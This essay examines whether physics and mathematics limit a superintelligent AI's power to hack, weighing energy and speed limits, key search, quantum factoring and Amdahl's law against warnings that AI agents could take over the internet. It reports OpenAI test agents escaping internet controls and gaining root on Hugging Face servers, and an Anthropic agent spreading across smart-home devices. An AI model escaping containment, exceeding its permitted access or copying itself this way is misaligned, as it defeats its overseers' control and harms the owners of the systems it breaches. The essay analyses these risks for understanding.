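# Physical limits on what a superintelligent system could do in cyberspace, and how to tell a larger risk from a different kind of risk

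## The claim, the sceptical reply and the terms needed to judge them

Computer networks carry money, medical records and the commands that run power stations, so a machine able to break into any of them would be very powerful. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Several of the security specialists Sabin (2026) interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* called the idea far-fetched or close to impossible.

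Some people go further than Amodei's forecast and claim that a superintelligent system could get into any computer and from there control much of the physical world. Such a system would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including computer security, which is roughly the sense in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used the word "superintelligence". People who expect AI to prevail do not always offer a mechanism. "It will figure out how to get its way, and we don't know how," said Matt Chessen of the RAND research institute in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*. Sceptics object to the missing mechanism. In Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained about arguments that jump from an AI that can hack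 everything to one that controls everything, and then to one that kills everyone.

### How a break-in works

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software, hardware or configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. For example, a web form might treat a visitor's text as a command to the database behind it, or an administrator might forget to put a password on a storage server. To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method for turning the flaw into a result. The attacker also needs access, which is a route by which the exploit can reach the machine, such as an open internet connection, an email that an employee opens or a stolen password. An attacker with both can gain control, the ability to run commands of their choosing. On many servers, the highest level of control is root access, which lets an intruder read, change or delete almost anything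 on the machine.

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Installing updates does not protect against one, though other defences may, such as barriers between networks or staff who watch for odd behaviour.

AI agents carried out these stages in an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models, which were working as agents, meaning that they used software tools to take actions over many steps. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents got round the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They then used exposed login credentials belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, together with other security weaknesses, to run code on dozens of the company's servers. They gained root access on one of them. The credentials mattered because an intruder who has valid ones can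 log in without having to break the login system.

A botnet is a set of hijacked machines under one control. Most are typically cheap, badly secured devices. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) lists Android TV boxes, smart appliances and security cameras. Controllers use botnets to send spam, plant malicious software or flood a target with bogus traffic, none of which requires the individual devices to be intelligent. In 2016 a botnet named Mirai, built from devices such as routers and internet cameras, disrupted Dyn, one of the largest American providers of the service that translates website names into network addresses. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went offline for many users. Mirai could enter only the kinds of device its programmers had prepared it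 for. The worry in 2026 is that a botnet running AI could work out how to enter an unfamiliar device without a programmer's help.

### The sceptical argument, premise by premise

Put in order, the sceptical reply to the larger claim goes like this:

1. Computation is physical. Every computer needs matter, energy and time, so any attacker, however intelligent, has a finite amount of computing.
2. Some defences do not give way to any amount of computing that an attacker could gather.
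3. Breaking into a system takes a flaw or a stolen key, a route to the machine, and time to use them.
4. Control of computers is not control of matter.
5. Therefore faster computation does not give unlimited power, either over computers or through them.

Computation is almost certainly physical and finite, but this constrains an attacker rather little because the physical limits are so high. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, estimated that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows.

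It is also nearly certain that some defences, though not necessarily all, can resist any feasible amount of computing. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) gives the simple example of an attacker guessing a random password, who needs a certain number of guesses on average and can make them only as fast as the available computing allows. A password of twelve characters picked at random from the 94 on a standard keyboard has about 4.8 × 10²³ possibilities. An attacker has to try half of them on average, which takes around 7,500 years at a trillion guesses a second. Guessing a million times faster would cut this to under three days, but adding four more characters to the password would multiply the work by 78 million. Which defences in everyday use are this strong is an empirical question. Experts believe that most encryption is hard to break, for example, but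 they have not proved it.

The premise that an attacker needs a flaw or key, a route and time is close to true by definition, so the evidence has to settle how scarce those things are. If flaws are plentiful and an AI finds thousands of them, the need for a flaw protects nobody, even though the premise is still true.

Someone who hijacks a pump's controller can make the pump do only what it is physically able to do. But computers already run many pumps, and people act on what their screens show them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that AI agents could paralyse the internet, still allowed in CBS News that they might obtain an authorised user's credentials and shut down a power station, or impersonate people and issue false commands. How much of the physical world an attacker could affect through computers depends on particular machines and the people who run them, and can only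 be found out by examining them.

So the conclusion follows, but it is weak, because "not unlimited" covers everything from a nuisance to a catastrophe. As the computer scientist Moshe Vardi told CBS News, "it doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster". The argument refutes the claim that intelligence makes an attacker omnipotent, but it doesn't establish what a finite attacker could do. Amodei was describing a finite attacker, a botnet that might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

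### Speed, numbers and quality

The conclusion is about *faster* computation, but speed is only one way a mind could exceed ours. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but events in the outside world would seem very slow to it. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's example of a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches sink toward the carpet for several hours. (A cup falls from table height in about 0.4 seconds, so it would seem to take a little over one hour.) The example shows how much thinking fits into a moment, but it also helps the sceptic, because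 the thinking does not make the cup land any sooner. An attacker running at this speed would wait what felt like 17 minutes for a server that takes a tenth of a second to reply. If the plan needed an employee to log in the next morning, eight hours away, the wait would feel like nine years. Speed also does not supply missing facts, and Sandberg warns that fast decisions may be poor because so little data has arrived when the system makes them.

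Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* follows Bostrom in defining a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Such a system does best at work that can be split into parts. Hacking often can, because ten thousand copies of an agent can try ten thousand targets, and it hardly matters if each copy spends most of its time waiting. Extra copies have nothing to do when every step depends on the result of the one before. Sandberg gives an example of each kind of work: many processors can share the job of adding up a long list of numbers, but they can't share the job of calculating the paths of three bodies that pull on one another.

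A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot in practice do at all, much as humans can do things that no other animal can. A participant in the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* wondered whether this is only greater speed, since a patient person with pencil and paper can carry out, step by step, anything that a computer can. That is right in principle, but the distinction holds in practice. A trillion steps, which an ordinary processor can finish in a few minutes, would take that person about 32,000 years at one step a second, and following the steps does not guarantee understanding them.

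The sceptical argument is strongest against speed alone. A system that thinks like a competent human hacker, but 10,000 times faster, is still limited to flaws that such a hacker could find, and it cannot make a server respond or a pump run any faster. A large number of agents would ease the limits on time and access, because the system could attack many targets at once and would need to breach only some of them. A system with higher-quality thinking might find flaws in software that every human expert considers sound, or routes into a network that its defenders never thought to watch. Amodei wrote about a swarm, which is closest to the collective form, so a reply that addresses only speed does not answer his warning.

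The argument needs some care even when it is made against speed. Sandberg points out that fast calculation is often valuable because it gets one thing done before another; Japan's earthquake warning system stops trains before the shaking reaches them. Similarly, an attacker who finishes an exploit before the owner installs the fix benefits without being any cleverer than the owner. On Bostrom's account, as *Superintelligence 5* reports it, the three forms differ in "direct reach", the tasks each is good at, but share the same "indirect reach", since any one of them could eventually produce the other two. A mind running a million times faster than ours would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day and might spend that day designing a better mind. How well this would work depends on how much of the research has to wait for experiments, which nobody knows yet.

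### Hard limits and practical constraints

A hard limit is a bound that no attacker can pass, set by physics or by a mathematical proof whose assumptions hold. A practical constraint slows or stops attackers today, but more skill, money or time could remove it. People on both sides of the dispute confuse the two.

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, built this distinction into a scale of how far AI might advance in computer security. At the *status quo*, AI speeds up human experts but makes too many errors to work alone. *Reliable and independent* AI does not need a person to check each step, so its owner can run many copies, faster than anyone could supervise. *Expert* AI matches the best humans at creative work such as finding new flaws, given only general instructions, which would give a small criminal group skills that now belong mainly to states.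 At the *hard limits* level, AI has passed every human expert and is limited only by what is impossible or would take infeasible resources. It might get there by fighting simulated battles against itself, as programs did to master chess and Go, and by connecting branches of the field that no single person has mastered together.

These types of ability are undated and need not advance together. Lohn allows for a future in which AI finds flaws like an expert but still writes unreliable code. His April 2025 account of the status quo, in which AI assistants need step-by-step guidance, quickly became outdated. Agents have since escaped from a test and run code on dozens of another company's servers.

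Lohn gives fairly ordinary examples of limits that would stop even the most advanced attacker. One is the number of guesses needed to find a random password. An intruder also cannot copy data out of a network faster than the connection carries it, or store more data than the available memory holds. Some software has been formally proven secure, and no intelligence can break it directly while the proof's assumptions hold.

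Lohn's last level, *breaking limits*, is outside the scope of his study. An AI at that level would do things we believe to be impossible, such as solving the halting problem (deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop) or predicting chaotic systems. Lohn thinks this is unlikely. He considers it more likely that a sufficiently intelligent system would find some unforeseen way to make a limit's *assumptions* false without breaking the limit itself.

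This is the most useful idea in the paper, and it applies even without a superintelligence. The arithmetic about passwords assumes that the attacker has to guess. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had found working credentials, so the arithmetic, though correct, did not apply to those logins. Sandberg gives another example from mathematics. Computer scientists do not expect anyone to find a method that efficiently solves every instance of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Engineers who design circuits still solve the instances they care about, using rules of thumb that would fail on others. Even when a problem is proven to be hard in general, the case an attacker faces may be easy.

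The opposite mistake is to treat a practical constraint as a law of nature. Johnson reports that Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, saw "zero chance" that Anthropic's most capable models could copy themselves out and run in the wild, because the machines they need exist essentially only in data centres. About a month later, Anthropic described experiments in which an AI agent pooled the computing power of cheap connected devices to run other AI models. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) that running a small model on cheap TVs does not make a security crisis. Tait may well be right about the largest models for now, but "zero" is too strong, because the obstacle he names depends on how much hardware a capable model needs and who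 owns that hardware, and both can change.

### A larger risk or a different one

If a gain in capability gets an attacker past a practical constraint, the resulting increase in risk may be quantitative or qualitative. A quantitative increase makes known types of harm, caused by known routes, more frequent, larger or cheaper to cause. A qualitative increase changes what can happen, who can cause it, or whether existing defences can work at all. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who co-wrote a study of Mirai, takes the quantitative view of self-spreading AI. "It's not going to do new stuff," he told Engadget; he expects it to change the economics between attackers and defenders. He may be right, but a large enough fall in the cost of an attack can also change who is able to mount one, so a separate test is needed to decide whether an increase is quantitative or qualitative.

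A claim about what an AI could do in cyberspace is easiest to judge by starting with the firmest obstacles. The first is physics, because a plan that needs more energy than exists, or signals faster than light, fails however intelligent the planner is. The second is mathematics, which involves checking which encryption and software rest on proof, and on what assumptions. The remaining obstacles depend on evidence about how many more flaws extra computing finds and turns into exploits, how far an attack spreads before defenders clean it up, and what a hijacked computer can make physical machinery do. It is worth asking whether the risk is larger or of a different kind, and how anyone would measure the change, only after the claim has passed these checks.

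## Checking a claim against physics: energy, signal speed and bandwidth

Physics sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off and a maximum on its speed. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum on heat in 1961. Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

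Erasing a bit requires a minimum amount of energy. Before erasure the bit could be either 0 or 1, and afterward it is 0 in both cases. The basic laws of motion never turn two different states into the same state, so the difference between the two cases must still exist somewhere. If the computer no longer holds it, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. An operation that loses no information, such as changing every 0 to a 1 and every 1 to a 0, has no such minimum.

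Quantum mechanics limits how fast a computer can run. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E (counted from its lowest possible energy) needs at least h/4E seconds to reach a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A quantum system is a blend of components that oscillate at frequencies proportional to their energies. It reaches a distinguishable state only when the components have drifted far enough out of step to cancel, which takes longer when the average energy is low. In a long sequence of such states, each step takes at least twice this minimum time on average, so adding one joule to a computer speeds it up by at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. The computer only has to contain this energy, whereas it uses up the energy in Landauer's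 limit.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applies the speed limit to an imaginary one-kilogram laptop. If all its mass were available as energy (E = mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules), it could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and removing its errors would mean passing about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's total output, through a one-litre box. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored a bit that could change 10¹⁵ times a second, together they could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

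Today's chips are nowhere near this. The H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). If a tenth of the transistors switch on each tick, which is typical, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is nearly 10²¹ times higher, mostly because chips use billions of atoms to store a bit instead of one atom. Newer chips are several times faster, but that hardly changes a gap of this size.

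The energy gap is smaller. Ho and colleagues estimate that switching one logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. Engineers can't close all of this gap with conventional designs. A bit held by an energy barrier near the minimum would keep flipping at random, so reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, and chips also use a lot of energy charging the wires that carry signals. Allowing for these requirements, Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times more efficient than the H100, give or take a factor of five. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) estimates only a factor of ten, but for the low-level efficiency of the circuitry rather than the energy used by a whole arithmetic operation. On either estimate, conventional chips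 would stop improving well above Landauer's minimum.

### Trying every key

Searching for an encryption key is the standard example of a physically infeasible task. AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's stored data and internet traffic, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, and an attacker with no better method must try them one by one. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued from the energy this would take in a 1996 textbook, and reprinted the argument in *The Doghouse* (2009). He imagined a perfectly efficient computer, cooled to 3.2 kelvins, that only counted. With the Sun's entire output for 32 years, it could count to 2¹⁹², but it would have no energy left to test any of the keys.

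The calculation is easy to repeat at room temperature. Suppose, very generously to the attacker, that moving on to the next key and testing it erases just one bit:

- For a 128-bit key, 2¹²⁸ is 3.4 × 10³⁸, and multiplying by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules gives 9.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, or about 270 terawatt-hours. The world's data centres use more electricity than this in a year.
- For a 256-bit key, 2²⁵⁶ is 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, which gives 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ joules. The Sun will emit about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules in a life of ten billion years, so the search needs nearly three trillion Suns. Cooling the computer to 3.2 kelvins would bring this down to about 30 billion.

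These figures are the energy needed to try every key; on average, an attacker would need half as much. Landauer's limit therefore rules out the 256-bit search for any machine that erases a bit per key, but not the 128-bit search. The claim that thermodynamics protects 128-bit keys is wrong, or at least leaves out a step.

The calculation still needs the energy that a real computer uses to test a key. For each key, the attacker has to set up the cipher, run it and compare the result. *GPG's vulnerability to brute force*, a mailing-list discussion about a popular encryption program, gives a guess of between 100,000 and a million bit changes per test. A real chip also uses far more energy on each change than Landauer's minimum. The last row of the table assumes that a test takes 1,000 of the H100's arithmetic operations, at 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule. This is crude, but an error by a factor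 of a hundred would not affect the conclusion.

| Energy spent on each key | All 128-bit keys | All 256-bit keys |
|---|---|---|
| One erased bit at room temperature | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ J | 3.3 × 10⁵⁶ J |
| A million erased bits at room temperature | 9.8 × 10²³ J | 3.3 × 10⁶² J |
| 1,000 operations on an H100 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ J | 8.3 × 10⁶⁷ J |

Humanity uses roughly 6 × 10²⁰ joules a year. If testing each key erases a million bits, the 128-bit search would take about 1,600 years' worth of that energy even on a perfect machine. On H100s it would take 400 million years' worth. The 200-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues think possible would reduce the H100 figure to two million years' worth.

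The 128-bit search faces an enormous practical constraint, and the 256-bit search comes close to facing a hard limit. The 2.4 × 10²⁹ joules that H100s would need for the 128-bit search is about ten minutes of the Sun's total output. A civilisation that had surrounded its star with solar panels could supply that much energy, but an attacker on Earth could not, and others would notice it building the panels long before it finished.

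### Reversible and quantum computers

Schneier's claim that changing a bit always takes energy is not quite right. Ian Goldberg (2001) objected on a cryptography mailing list that the argument ignores reversible computing. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, had shown in 1973 that a computer can perform any calculation using only steps that lose no information. To search for a key this way, a machine would test a candidate, note whether it worked, run the test backwards to restore its memory, and go on to the next candidate. It would recover nearly all the energy it put into each step. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), classical physics sets no known minimum on the energy such a computation uses.

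So the qualification "for any machine that erases a bit per key" matters, but the speed limit applies to reversible machines too. Suppose a reversible computer made of ordinary matter ran at Lloyd's 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram, and each test took a million operations. To try every 256-bit key in one year, it would need the mass of about 180,000 Suns. A single kilogram could try every 128-bit key in less than ten hours. The 256-bit search is therefore infeasible even with reversible computing, because of the speed limit rather than the energy needed to erase bits. Whether the 128-bit search is possible depends on what engineers can build.

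They can't build anything of the kind yet. Vaire, a start-up founded in 2021 to develop reversible chips (Fortune, 2025), has a prototype that it hopes will be several times more efficient than chips now on sale. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and that theoretical estimates put the possible efficiency gain at up to 4,000-fold. Even if an H100 became 4,000 times more efficient, the 128-bit search would use as much energy as humanity uses in about 100,000 years.

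Quantum computers offer a larger saving. In 1996 Lov Grover published a quantum method that searches 2ᵏ possibilities in roughly 2^(k/2) steps, by gradually making the right answer more likely to appear when the machine reads out its result. *Resource Constraint Estimation of In-Quantum Implementated Mini-AES* (2025) describes the effect as halving a cipher's security level, from 128 bits to 64 or from 256 to 128. This would seem to make 128-bit keys breakable, since 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and an H100 performs that many arithmetic operations in five hours.

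But Grover's steps have to happen one after another, and each of them runs the whole cipher. At a million steps a second, which is optimistic for a machine that must constantly correct its own errors, one quantum computer would need about 585,000 years to find a 128-bit key. Adding machines helps much less than it does in an ordinary search, which a thousand machines finish a thousand times sooner. *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) explains that with Grover's method, finishing in 1/x of the time takes x² machines. Finding the key in one year would therefore take about 340 billion quantum computers.

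NIST, the American standards agency, uses a different measure and reaches a similar result. It assumes that a quantum computer might perform about 2⁴⁰ operations in sequence in a year. With that limit, its formula for AES-128 gives a total of 2¹³⁰ quantum operations, compared with 2¹⁴³ for an ordinary computer. Later researchers have designed more efficient circuits that reduce the quantum figure to about 2¹¹⁷, which is still more than 10³⁵. Error correction adds further operations. For a comparable search against SHA-256, the function used in Bitcoin mining, *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites an estimate that the circuitry and error correction multiply the simple count of steps by about 2³⁸, or 275 billion.

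Better engineering could reduce much of this overhead, but it can't reduce the number of steps much, because mathematicians have proved that no quantum method does better than Grover's at blind search. Searching for a 256-bit key would take 2¹²⁸ sequential steps. Even at 10¹⁵ steps a second, the rate at which Lloyd thinks a single bit in ordinary matter could change, the search would take a million times the age of the universe.

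### Distance and bandwidth

Most attacks involve sending messages to other people's computers and waiting for replies, rather than a search of this kind, and the limit on signal speed causes delays that attackers would notice. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. New York and London are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply take at least 56 milliseconds. To a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one, that would feel like 56 seconds. Even a perfectly straight link through a vacuum would only reduce the real delay to 37 milliseconds.

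Delay matters when an attack needs many exchanges, each depending on the last. A thousand such exchanges between New York and London take at least 56 seconds, however clever the attacker is. This does little to help a human defender, who might need that long just to read the first alert. The attacker can also avoid most of the delay by working from a hijacked machine in the same building as its target, where replies would take well under a millisecond.

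The same delay applies inside a computer. Ho and colleagues note that light travels only 16 centimetres in one tick of an H100's clock. In Lloyd's imaginary laptop, about ten centimetres across, each bit could flip around ten billion times before a signal crossed from one side to the other. A very fast mind therefore has to be very small or consist of parts that do most of their work without exchanging signals. A system spread over several continents could not think as one mind at a million times human speed. It would behave more like a large organisation whose offices write to each other, which is closer to a collective superintelligence than to a speed superintelligence.

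Bandwidth, the rate at which a connection carries data, limits how quickly an attacker can steal a large amount of information. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, which takes 2.2 hours to copy at one gigabit a second, the speed of a good office connection. At 10 megabits a second, 1% of that speed, it takes just over nine days. Lohn points out that attackers do some things slowly on purpose to avoid looking suspicious. An attacker with a gigabit connection may have to accept the slower rate, because a link that suddenly runs at full capacity attracts attention.

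How much this protects the owner depends on what the attacker wants. The complete records of a hospital or the design files for an aircraft may take up many terabytes, and nine days gives the owner a fair chance to notice the copying. But a 256-bit key crosses the slower link in 26 microseconds. A command to delete the hospital's records is also small, and an attacker can encrypt them for ransom on the hospital's own machines without copying anything out.

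### Thinking and waiting

An attack contains some work that a faster mind would speed up, such as reading code and choosing what to try next, and some waiting that it would not. Amdahl's law gives the combined effect. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but it applies to any process of which only a part gets faster. If a fraction p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

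1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-day hacking operation might consist of six days of thinking and four of waiting for servers to respond, employees to log in and scheduled tasks to run. (The 60/40 split is illustrative, and the true proportion varies between operations.) If the attacker thinks 1,000 times faster, the six days of thinking shrink to about nine minutes, but the four days of waiting remain. The formula gives 1/(0.4 + 0.0006), so the whole operation becomes only about 2.5 times faster. Making the attacker a million times faster would save less than nine more minutes.

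The result is very sensitive to how much waiting there is:

| Share of the time spent thinking | Overall gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Gain if thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 91 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 1,000 times |

Faster thinking greatly speeds up the search for a flaw in a program the attacker has already copied, because that work is nearly all thinking. It helps very little with getting an employee of a particular company to approve a payment, since most of that time is spent waiting. A sceptic who cites Amdahl's law against AI hacking in general therefore has to specify which kind of work is involved.

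There are also two good replies to the sceptic. The first is that Amdahl's law limits the speed of a single operation, but an attacker can run many at once. If the system has enough computers to run 1,000 copies of the operation against different targets, it completes them all in four days. A human team completing one every ten days would need more than 27 years. Each operation is only 2.5 times faster, but the system completes 2,500 times as many per day.

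The other reply is that the split between thinking and waiting is partly the attacker's choice. Human hackers have little reason to remove a four-hour wait if they would sleep through it. A faster attacker could prepare for every likely response while it waited for the real one, work from a machine close to the target, or pick a route that did not depend on an employee. If it cut the four days of waiting to four hours, the whole operation would take four hours and nine minutes, 58 times faster than the original. It might also drop deliberate delays if it expected to finish before anyone could react to an alarm.

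Both replies have weak points. Running many operations helps a criminal who is willing to rob any of a thousand companies. It helps much less against one particular power station, because the waits come one after another and a thousand simultaneous attempts would alert the defenders. Some waits are also outside the attacker's control. If the only person with the right access is on holiday until Monday, the attacker has to find another way in or wait.

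### A limit on one method

Like the earlier arithmetic about passwords, the arithmetic of key search applies only to an attacker who has to guess. The key has to be on the computers that encrypt and decrypt, and the message appears in plain text on somebody's screen. An attacker who controls one of those computers can copy the key, which is only 32 bytes long, instead of searching for it. Schneier added, right after reprinting his argument, that in the real world there are smarter ways in than trying every key.

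People often mistake a limit on one method for a limit on the goal, and it is easy to do the same with the other figures in this section. Moving a terabyte over a slow connection takes nine days, but someone with access to the building could walk out with a disk. The 56-millisecond delay applies only to an attacker who stays on the far side of the Atlantic, and the 2.5-fold gain from Amdahl's law applies only to one who keeps to a plan designed for humans.

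One way to check an argument that a physical limit rules out an attack is to write down what the attacker wants and ask whether every way of getting it runs into the limit. Sometimes every way does. For example, nothing in London can react to an event in New York within 18 milliseconds, because no signal could arrive by then, so a plan that depends on such a reaction will fail. "The attacker cannot break 256-bit encryption" is a much weaker claim than it looks, because it also depends on the key being safe from theft and the cipher having no mathematical shortcut, and physics can't establish either.

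## Checking what rests on mathematics: encryption and proven software

A key search takes as long as physics dictates only if the cipher has no mathematical shortcut, and one cipher, the one-time pad, has been proven to have none. The sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, combine each letter of the message with one letter of the key, and never reuse the key. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that an eavesdropper then learns nothing from the encrypted text except its length. Suppose the encrypted text has five letters. For every possible five-letter message, exactly one key would have produced that text, and all the keys are equally likely. An attacker who tried all 11,881,376 keys would get every five-letter string and have no way to tell which one the sender wrote.

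Unlimited computing would not help an attacker break a one-time pad, so the pad is a hard limit in the full sense. Its assumptions can still fail. During the Second World War, a Soviet office printed some pages of key twice, which let American codebreakers later read parts of about 3,000 messages. The pad is also inconvenient, because encrypting a terabyte requires first delivering a terabyte of key by a safe route.

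Almost everyone therefore uses short keys, which Shannon's argument shows can be broken in principle. If a long message is encrypted with a 256-bit key, usually only one key decrypts it into readable text, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could find that key by trying them all. AES is secure only if finding the key takes an infeasible amount of work. Public-key systems, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the owner of the matching secret key can decrypt, also depend on a problem being infeasible to solve. RSA, the best-known of these, would fail if someone could quickly split a very large number into its two prime factors. Nobody has proved that finding an AES key or factoring such a number is hard.

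### Why there is no proof

Someone who has a message and its encrypted form can check a guessed AES key almost instantly. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP, and the class it can solve quickly P. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Whether P equals NP has been an open question since 1971. If they are equal, then anything that is quick to check is also quick to find, including keys. A proof that keys are hard to find would therefore also prove that P and NP differ, which nobody knows how to do. (Strictly, this applies to ciphers whose keys can grow without limit. AES has only three key sizes, so a proof would have to give a minimum number of steps for one fixed problem, and mathematicians have few tools for that either.)

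Even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that encryption is safe. It would show that some cases of some problems are hard, but a cipher is safe only if nearly every key is hard to find. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a public-key system on the problem of choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total. The worst cases of this problem are as hard as any problem in NP, but the lists their system produced had a hidden pattern, which Adi Shamir used to break the system in 1982.

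Lattice-based schemes partly address this. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and a typical problem is to recover secret numbers from many equations that are each slightly wrong. Without the errors, school algebra would solve it. Oded Regev proved in 2005 that a quick way of solving random cases would also give a quick quantum method for the worst cases of certain other lattice problems. So the random cases are hard if those worst cases are hard for quantum computers, but nobody has proved that those worst cases are hard.

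We trust all these systems mainly because experts have tried to break them and failed. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard people have tried and on the kind of cipher. Designers of ciphers like AES make the structure as messy as they can, which Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) compares to burying a tractor in quicksand under cement. Public-key systems can't be as messy, because they need mathematics that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, except for someone who has the secret. Only a handful of suitable problems are in use, and few people have spent their careers attacking them.

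### How Shor's algorithm removed a limit

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His method turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of a number such as 7 by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again, repeating every four steps. Raising 7 to half of four gives 7², or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5.

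For the 617-digit numbers in common RSA keys, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to write out. A quantum computer can process a huge number of powers in combination, then make them interfere so that answers that don't fit the pattern mostly cancel. A version of Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption, the other main public-key system in use before the lattice-based ones. Shor's method reduces the work of factoring by far more than Grover's search reduces the work of attacking AES, because it exploits a pattern that Grover's search doesn't assume exists.

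Estimates of the size of the quantum computer needed for this have shrunk. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) reports a 2019 estimate for RSA-2048 of 20 million physical qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits) running for about eight hours, and says a Google researcher cut the number of qubits 20-fold in May 2025. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, lowered the estimate to 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, a company developing cat qubits. Their figure assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without one type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit went only about an hour without that error, they would need roughly 45,000 qubits. For elliptic curves, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic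 Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits of a more conventional type could find a key in minutes.

AI is already helping to reduce these figures. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a search guided by a language model to redesign the circuit, and cut the number of its most resource-intensive logic operations by up to 79% compared with a 2025 design. But all such estimates are uncertain. According to *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026), at the error rates superconducting machines have achieved, the plausible range for RSA-2048 spans a factor of about forty, and its middle is several times higher than the usual figure.

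Nobody has built a machine of this size, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and keep them until someone does. Shor found a shortcut where people had believed there was none, though he did not refute any theorem. The shortcut runs on a type of computer that they had not considered when they formed the belief.

### What AI has done to encryption so far

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without breaking it. The model Claude Mythos Preview, in 60 hours and at a cost of about $100,000, found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that cut the expected work of recovering the smallest key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the competition to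 become a standard, according to the security company Keyfactor. The attack contradicts *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, which held in March 2026 that large language models could attack only the code that implements encryption, not the mathematics.

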